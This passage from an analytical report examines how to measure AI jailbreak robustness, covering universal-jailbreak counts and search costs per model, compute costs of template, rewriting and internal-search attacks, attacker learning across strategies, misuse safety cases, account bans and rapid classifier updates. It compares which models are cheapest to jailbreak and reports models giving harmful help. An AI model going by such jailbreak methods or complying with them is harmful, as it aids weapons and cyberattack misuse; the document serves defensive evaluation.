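The researchers counted a candidate as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. To save money, they first tried every candidate on eight requests per domain and then on 24 more, dropping those that worked on fewer than half at either stage.

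The table gives results for four leading models in July 2026. The costs for the two strongest come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
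| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The highest cost is at least 240 times the lowest. Costs also vary for the same model, and a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to Grok 4.5 cost $24 to find.

These prices still depend on counting attempts. If a share q of the candidates is universal and each costs c dollars to test, finding one costs c/q dollars on average. About one random candidate in 16 was universal for Grok 4.5, and one in 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI also corrects for candidates that largely duplicate each other. Counting jailbreak methods instead of single prompts accounts for one discovery unlocking many goals, but in a random search, failed attempts still don't guide later ones.

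Experience makes the search much shorter. The expert did not tailor the candidate jailbreaks to any particular model, but 77% were universal for Grok 4.5 and 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker with the same knowledge would therefore need only one or two tries on average.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound for this kind of search, but an attacker who adapts to the target's replies might pay less. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because running them on so many combinations would have cost too much, though they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. At $200 an hour, $14,000 would pay for 70 hours of expert work, about ten times as long as AISI needed for its hardest published cases.

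GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of why the omission matters. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI patched the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods. FAR.AI's result of zero, obtained after launch with fixed attacks, is compatible with these findings.

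FAR.AI's counts are also probably too low. Compared with human judgement, its automated grader missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. With those error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score the 75% needed to qualify. In biology the grader missed about a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average and usually fail to qualify. Some candidates did qualify for biology against the older Grok 4.3, so the grader must miss fewer successes for some jailbreaks than for others. Still, a count of zero in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

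### Computing cost

An attack that needs ten tries may cost far more than another that also needs ten, if it does more work between tries. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, therefore replace the number of attempts with the number of arithmetic operations that an attack requires. They estimate this from the size of each model involved and the amount of text it processes:

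operations to process a text ≈ 2 × number of parameters × length of the text in tokens

Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model processes. The total computation includes that used by the target model, any model that helps write the attack and the model that grades the replies. A risk-compute curve plots this total against the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded. One summary of the curve is the average computation per request by the time the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

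The table shows this figure, in trillions of operations, for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on 200 HarmBench requests. Each of the three attacks had up to ten steps. One used ready-made templates, another had a second model rewrite the prompt after each failure, and the third used the target's internal calculations to search for an effective string of text.

| Size of target (parameters) | Templates | Rewriting | Internal search |
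|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| 3 billion | 13.4 | 33.9 | 173.7 |
| 7 billion | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |

Against the largest model, rewriting succeeded on 97% of requests within ten steps and templates on 94%. But templates needed about 40% less computation than rewriting to succeed on half of the requests. The internal search needed about 18 times as much as templates.

The cost of the internal search rose twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, mostly because of model size rather than stronger resistance. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the search costs roughly 14 times as much. The number of steps needed probably grew by less than half.

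Computing cost is most useful for comparing automated attacks that run on the attacker's own hardware. It leaves out the time people spend thinking, which is most of what AISI's experts put into the attacks they develop. When the target is a commercial chatbot, the company runs the model and the attacker pays what it charges. Reusing an attack lowers the cost. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attack strings on one open model and tried them on another, where the strings worked on 15% of requests without a new search.

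### The chance that the next strategy succeeds

Hours, dollars and computing operations are totals, so they do not show whether an attacker is getting better, but the hazard measured in *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) could. In that study, an AI attacker tried up to ten strategies for getting an AI agent to carry out an illicit task, with up to ten messages per strategy. The hazard, the concept behind the hazard ratios in vaccine trials, is here the chance that a strategy succeeds if all the earlier ones have failed.

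If h₁ is the hazard for the first strategy, h₂ for the second and so on, the share of goals achieved within s strategies is:

1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₛ)

Suppose the hazard rises from 1% for the first strategy to 10% for the tenth. Attackers then achieve 43% of the goals. If the hazard instead falls from 10% to 1%, they also achieve 43%, because the order of the ten hazards doesn't affect the total. But if the trends continue, the eleventh strategy has an 11% chance of success in the first case and almost none in the second.

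Talokar and colleagues also add up the share of goals achieved after each strategy, so earlier successes raise the total. Over ten strategies, the total is 1.9 for the rising hazard and 3.2 for the falling one. A lower total normally indicates a more robust system, but here the system with the lower total is at greater risk from the next strategy. A tester concerned about learning should therefore publish the hazard for each strategy as well as the total.

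In the experiment, later strategies added less than earlier ones. Talokar and colleagues scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed, from 0 to 100, and kept the best score among the strategies tried. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average was 16.0 with a single direct request, 28.0 with up to five strategies and 32.3 with up to ten. For the open model Qwen3-Next, the corresponding averages were 35.1, 67.8 and 72.7.

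Attackers may still be able to learn despite these diminishing gains, which could reflect how little opportunity this attacker had to learn from one strategy to the next. It adapted its messages within each strategy, but another model apparently wrote the strategies in advance, since the same ones served for attacks in seven languages.

Even if attackers learn from failures, the hazard might not rise, because they tend to achieve the easy goals first and leave the harder ones. A tester could separate the two effects by showing a random subset of attackers the records of earlier failures on a goal. If those attackers succeed more often than the others on the same goals, learning is the likely reason.

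### Variants that escape

The closest parallel in epidemiology is a new variant that escapes a vaccine's protection. An efficacy estimate can be accurate for the old variant and much too high for the new one, as happened when Omicron replaced earlier Covid-19 variants. Tests with the first version of Shade were misleading about Opus 4.5 for the same reason.

The comparison with vaccines fails because attackers can choose which model to attack. A virus mutates at random and does not look for the person with the weakest immunity. Someone refused by one model can try another, so the cost of getting prohibited help may be the $58 it takes to jailbreak Grok 4.5, even if another developer has raised the cost of jailbreaking its own model above $14,000. This applies only if the weaker model is capable enough to give useful help.

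Attackers can also share their methods. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak without repeating the search, whereas a variant has to spread from one infected person to another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. The chance that a given attacker has a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on what others have found.

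Developers have an advantage too, since they can usually fix a jailbreak for all users once they know about it. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that confidentiality agreements can make it unclear whether a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may warn others.

### Attackers who don't learn

Many attackers do not learn in this way, and attempt counts still describe them well. A program that makes random changes to a prompt does not improve after failures, so SABER can forecast its success. People who give up after one attempt do not learn either, so the single-attempt success rate still applies to them. AISI expects novices to need far longer than its experts to develop a universal jailbreak, so many will probably give up before they find one, but a novice who copies someone else's jailbreak can succeed immediately.

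Hours and dollars are also imperfect measures because they depend on the tester's skills and tools. AISI broke the first system in ten minutes because someone had already published the attack, and that figure excludes the time spent finding it. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has its toolkit, and they exclude the cost of building it. Prices can also fall without any change to the target model. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models were more successful attackers, so a cheap automated attacker released next year may do what requires an expert today.

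A forecast can combine both kinds of measurement. Let D be the chance that an attacker finds or copies a universal jailbreak, S the chance of achieving a goal with ordinary attempts, and U the chance of achieving it with the jailbreak. Then:

chance of achieving the goal = (1 − D) × S + D × U

Suppose an attacker's ordinary attempts have a combined 0.1% chance of success, the universal jailbreak works 90% of the time, and 1% of attackers have it. The overall chance of success is then about 1%, and nine-tenths of it comes from the jailbreak. Halving the success rate of ordinary attempts would lower the overall chance only to 0.95%, while halving the share of attackers who have the jailbreak would lower it to 0.55%.

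## An example safety case: from red-team results to expected harm

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know the chance that one attacker achieves one goal, how many people will try to misuse the model, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine these into an estimate of expected harm per year. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The paper's example is for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, help people cause large-scale harm.

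### The people the safeguards have to stop

The example concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice must work for at least two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. They call each such effort a "misuse attempt", though one attempt could include thousands of individual attacks on the safeguards.

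The hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. It checks users' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and pays people who report jailbreaks. Every 24 hours, it retrains the safeguards on the jailbreaks it has found.

The safety case has to show that the assistant adds less expected harm than a set threshold. To choose the threshold, the developer translates the risk levels in its safety policy into a number, such as deaths or dollars of damage per year.

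### From red-team hours to a misuser's costs

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A red team, people paid to attack the system, then tries to get answers. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent evading safeguards.

The shape of this curve depends on how the safeguards fail. Suppose each try takes ten minutes and the safeguards block 99% of tries. One answer then takes about 17 hours on average, and 90 answers take 1,500 hours. If a red-team member instead finds a universal jailbreak that always works, and finding it takes 40 hours, the effort is the same whether the project needs three answers or 90. The curve captures both cases without a separate estimate of the block rate.

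Several rules make the test easier for the red team than for a real novice, so that any error is likely to overstate the risk. Members can start with the easiest requests, and they learn how each answer scored. Clymer and colleagues also want members to own no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer not to find problems that delay a release.

Banning red-team members would waste their time, so the system instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Experts estimate the time for illegal methods, which the testers cannot use.

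The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. The extension has the same weakness as extending a success curve beyond the number of attempts tested, so Clymer and colleagues recommend that red-teaming continue after release.

### From costs to expected harm

The next step is to work out how much the extra time would slow a project down. Let Q be the number of requests a novice would make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) the extra days needed to get r requests past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice makes the same requests in the same order, only more slowly:

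chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

Some people will give up before they get that far. The model therefore averages the chance of success over how long different people are willing to work:

expected harm per year = projects per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The harm added by the assistant is this figure minus the harm expected if the assistant did not exist. (The paper's equation for the world without the assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected model, apparently a misprint.)

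Suppose a novice needs 90 answers and makes three requests a day, so the project takes 30 days without safeguards. Anyone who gets all 90 answers has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who gets fewer has none. Twenty people start a project each year. Half would work for 30 days, but only a tenth would work for 120. Without safeguards, the expected number of successes is 20 × 50% × 10%, or one a year. If safeguards add 90 days, the expected number falls to 0.2 a year. If 0.1 successes a year would have happened without AI, the assistant adds 0.1 a year with safeguards and would have added 0.9 without them.

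This calculation accounts for attack volume in two ways. It includes the time that attacks within a project take, which the red team measures. It also multiplies by the number of projects, so if 40 people start a project each year instead of 20, the added harm doubles.

### Which inputs are measured

| Input | Source | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Time to evade safeguards | Red team | Measured, then extrapolated |
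| Time to replace a banned account | Second red team and experts | Partly measured |
| Chance of success with an unprotected model | Capability tests and experts | Partly measured |
| Requests per day | Capability tests and experts | Partly measured |
| Chance of success without AI | Experts | Judged |
| How long people persist | Experts | Judged |
| Projects per year | Experts | Judged |
| Damage per success | Experts | Judged |

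If experts could be wrong about the number of projects by a factor of ten, the estimate of harm could be too, however carefully the red team worked. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest choosing cautious values but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden developers for no benefit.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also has to assume the volume of attacks. It estimates the yearly damage from cyberattacks that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add, and treats the extra attacks as a fraction of those that already happen. For phishing and account takeover, the fraction is 20%. The estimate also depends on how much damage such attacks already do. As that baseline rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the added harm from a model with safety filters rises from $7.9 billion to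 $78.7 billion. This whole range is above the paper's reference level of $1 billion, so its conclusion holds even if the baseline is wrong by a factor of ten, but the size of the harm remains very uncertain.

### When a jailbreak becomes public

The estimate can change after release, because far more people then have access to the model and any of them may publish a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated this by having novices start projects at random times and having the safeguards stop working altogether on a chosen day. A project already under way keeps its progress and continues at the speed it would have without safeguards. For example, if a novice has spent 60 days reaching a point that would have taken 15 without safeguards, the project continues as if from day 15.

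With the example's parameters, the yearly rate of harm took three months to rise above the threshold. The imaginary developer promises to fix a problem or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. The rate rises slowly because harmful projects take weeks or months to finish. Clymer and colleagues say the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. If a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a one-month response would be too slow.

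The simulation also assumes that publishing the jailbreak doesn't change how many people start projects. That seems optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If twice as many people started projects after the release, the rate of harm would eventually level off twice as high, and it would probably cross the threshold sooner.

### How bans change the arithmetic

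Under leaky protection, an attacker with unlimited attempts eventually succeeds. A ban can prevent this by ending the series. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability d. To succeed on the second attempt, the attacker has to fail once, avoid a ban and then succeed, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − d)p. Adding up the probabilities for every possible attempt gives:

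chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The table shows the results when p is 1%.

| Chance of a ban after each failure | Average attempts per account | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 17 | 17% | 84% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 4.8% | 39% |
| 100% | 1 | 1% | 9.6% |

The block rate is 99% in every row, but the chance of success with one account ranges from 1% to 100%. A developer that knew d would not have to guess how many attempts an attacker makes on each account, but would still need to know how many accounts the attacker can get. The exact ban rule matters less, since a system that always bans an account after its fifth failure gives a 4.9% chance of success, almost the same as a system with a 20% chance of a ban after each failure.

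Clymer and colleagues count bans as lost time. When p is 1%, an attacker fails 99 times on average before succeeding. If a fifth of those failures lead to bans, the attacker needs about 20 replacement accounts. At five hours each, the accounts add 99 hours to the 17 hours spent on attempts.

Bans after failures are much less useful against an attacker who already has a universal jailbreak. If the jailbreak works 90% of the time and d is 20%, the attacker has an 80% chance of getting ten different answers before being banned. An attacker whose attempts each succeed 1% of the time has less than a one in a trillion chance. To stop the attacker with the jailbreak, the developer has to detect successes as well as failures.

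The formula assumes that p and d stay the same, but attackers may learn which requests look suspicious and avoid them. If goals differ in difficulty, using the average p overstates the attacker's chances, with or without bans.

### Defences that learn from attacks

A ban closely resembles what epidemiologists call immune boosting, in which resisting an exposure may strengthen a vaccinated person's immunity. The usual leaky model leaves this out and assumes the person is just as vulnerable to the next exposure. In the simplest version of boosting, anyone who resists once becomes fully immune. The first exposure that would have infected an unvaccinated person then determines whether a vaccinated person ever gets infected, so a 90% leaky vaccine prevents as many infections on average as a 90% all-or-nothing vaccine. Its cumulative efficacy stays at 90% however many exposures follow.

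The last row of the ban table works the same way. If every failure leads to a ban and nobody can open a second account, the chance of success stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker planned. But a ban stops only one account, and the next attacker faces the same safeguard. Retraining the safeguard on a failed attack is closer to boosting, because it can protect against everyone who uses that method.

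Developers can also learn from attacks that succeed. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that are now old, including GPT-4o. The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variations on each type, which the researchers used to train a filter on the defended model's inputs. Attacks of the same kind then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Attacks that used a modified version of the method, which was not included in the examples, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Across both groups of attacks, the average success rate was 12% without the variations and about 1.3% with the full set.

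These reductions are per attempt, so an attacker can still succeed by trying many times. If a modified attack worked half the time before the update, a 15-fold reduction would leave a 3.3% chance of success per attempt, and about an 82% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could identify successful jailbreaks after they happened. They consider rapid updates most useful when each failure does little damage, because the developer then has time to respond.

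Developers now make such updates to released models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one that followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. It also said the technique had not exposed any unique abilities, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The 99% figure doesn't measure how often someone who kept modifying the technique would get through.

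Updates can also relax a safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a less capable model. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests. Even so, a red-team result from before such a change may no longer be accurate, because it came from testing a different system.

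### Rating a single jailbreak

After the Amazon report, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Anthropic published an early version with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
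- Breadth: how many different tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it.

Capability gain, like vaccine efficacy, is measured against a baseline, in this case what other tools can already do. One of Anthropic's examples is a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, this jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would score zero for capability gain and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

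According to Anthropic, a jailbreak scores high on ease of weaponization if it works on the first or second try, and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. That makes sense if a person has to write each prompt, but if a program can do it, a thousand retries may take no more human effort than one. A low score would then understate the danger.

None of the four scores counts attackers or attempts, although a jailbreak that is easy to discover will presumably have more users. The scale can help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but the developer would still need to know how many people use each jailbreak to estimate expected harm.

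### Tasks with many steps

Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to show how Anthropic's classifiers might affect a task with many steps. The attacker has to complete every step. With an unprotected model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With safeguards, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting an equally detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting a partial one, which lowers the chance of completing the step to 50%. The overall chance per step is therefore:

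0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

These percentages come from the most successful participant in the bounty programme, so they probably overstate what most attackers could do. Small differences at each step compound over 50 steps, so the chance of finishing falls from 0.95^50, or 7.7%, without safeguards to 0.77^50, or about 0.0002%, with them. Sharma and colleagues describe this 36,000-fold reduction as five orders of magnitude.

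The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the steps are independent and that each allows only one try. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, one try each | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |
| 60% of attackers get full detail on every step, the rest on none | 7.7% | 4.6% | 1.7-fold |
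| Independent steps, three independent tries each | 99.4% | 54% | 1.8-fold |

In the second row, the average quality of the answers is the same as in the first, but the same attackers get all the good ones. A universal jailbreak would have roughly this effect. In the third row, an attacker notices when a step has failed and tries again, with a new chance of a detailed answer. Either change removes almost all of the benefit.

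Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration. They acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking more questions, and that real steps differ in difficulty. In their bounty programme, more than 30 reports got a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four did for the hardest. Uneven difficulty would help the defender. If half the steps had a 95% chance of success and half had 59%, the average would still be 77%, but the chance of finishing all 50 would be about a quarter of what it is with equal steps.

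### The matching step in epidemiology

Epidemiologists also have to turn a test result into a forecast for a whole population. According to Middleton and colleagues, modelers can use efficacy calculated from infection rates directly in a model of a leaky vaccine, and efficacy calculated from the share of people infected directly in a model of an all-or-nothing vaccine. Using either estimate in the other model requires a correction.

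In an epidemic, the amount of exposure isn't fixed in advance, because each infected person exposes others. If R₀ is the number of people each early case infects and v is the vaccinated share of the population, the expected number of infecting exposures per person, L, satisfies:

L = R₀ × [(1 − v)(1 − exp(−L)) + v(1 − exp(−(1 − e)L))]

The expression in square brackets is the share of the whole population infected. In the earlier example, where a trial measured 30% efficacy from the shares infected, R₀ was 2.6 and v was 60%. Entering 30% as the per-exposure efficacy, e, gives the simulated vaccine a cumulative efficacy of 12%. The trial's 30% already included the effect of repeated exposure, so the model counts that effect twice. Raising e to 51% makes the model reproduce the trial's result.

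A developer could make the same error with a jailbreak test. If attackers achieve 10% of goals within ten attempts, and the developer mistakes this for the success rate of a single attempt, the simple formula predicts 65% for ten attempts instead of the 10% that the test measured.

The correction can change policy. For a leaky vaccine, the share of people who must be vaccinated to prevent an epidemic is (1 − 1/R₀)/e, where e is the vaccine's efficacy. Middleton and colleagues use the example of whooping cough, with an R₀ of 14 and a measured efficacy of 75%. Without the correction, the required share is 124%, which is impossible to reach. With the corrected efficacy, vaccination alone could be enough, although they caution that the model is too simple to set real targets.

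Even with the right efficacy, the forecast depends on how the vaccine fails. Lee and colleagues compared leaky and all-or-nothing vaccines of equal efficacy over a wide range of conditions. The all-or-nothing vaccine always did at least as well as the leaky one. In about 35% of cases, it reduced the size of the epidemic by at least five percentage points more, and the largest difference was about 30 points. The difference was largest when efficacy was around 50%, the disease spread quickly and many people were vaccinated early. Assuming the wrong type could change which group a government should vaccinate first. *Leaky or polarised immunity* (Reyné, Kamiya and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison in a model that also tracks how long ago each person became immune.

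Clymer and colleagues' model does not account for successful attacks leading to more attacks, as one infection can lead to others. This can happen if a successful attacker shares a method, and assuming a fixed number of projects per year would then understate the harm.

### The data a developer would need

To replace the judged inputs with measurements, a developer would need records from its own service.

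| Data | Use in the calculation |
|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Estimates how many people start projects |
| Attempts per attacker | Gives the number of attempts to use in a forecast |
| Retries after a refusal | Shows whether people give up, repeat the request or improve it |
| Linked accounts | Separates one attacker with ten accounts from ten attackers |
| Undetected successes | Corrects a success rate that counts only known failures of the safeguards |

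Companies collect some of the data needed to estimate expected harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that look for signs of misuse in what users write and how they behave. Anthropic uses one set of classifiers to block harmful requests immediately and another, more powerful set to look for jailbreak attempts afterwards. Such systems could show how often people retry, at least for the attempts they detect.

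The published figures are much less useful for this purpose. Anthropic reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 16 times the 690,000 it reported for the same period a year earlier. But the newer total may include bans for breaking any of its terms, such as using the service from an unsupported country, while the description of the earlier total mentioned only its usage policy. Neither total shows how many of the accounts belonged to attackers, how many attempts those attackers made or how many accounts had the same owner. Users appealed 398,000 of the 2026 bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, so some of the banned users had done nothing wrong.

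OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government data requests and child-safety reports, which do not measure jailbreaking either. News reports occasionally include partial figures. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons over about a year. Some received step-by-step instructions, and OpenAI suspended the accounts. The article gives a rough number of people, but not how often each one tried or how many others went unnoticed.

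Undetected successes are the hardest to count, but a method epidemiologists use to estimate missed cases might help. Suppose one monitoring system finds 60 successful jailbreaks, a second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second system has found half of the first system's cases. If it also finds half of all cases, the total is about 100, and both systems missed about 20. The estimate will be too low if both systems tend to miss the same kinds of jailbreak. A developer could check for this by having testers add known jailbreaks to the service's traffic and counting how many each system catches.
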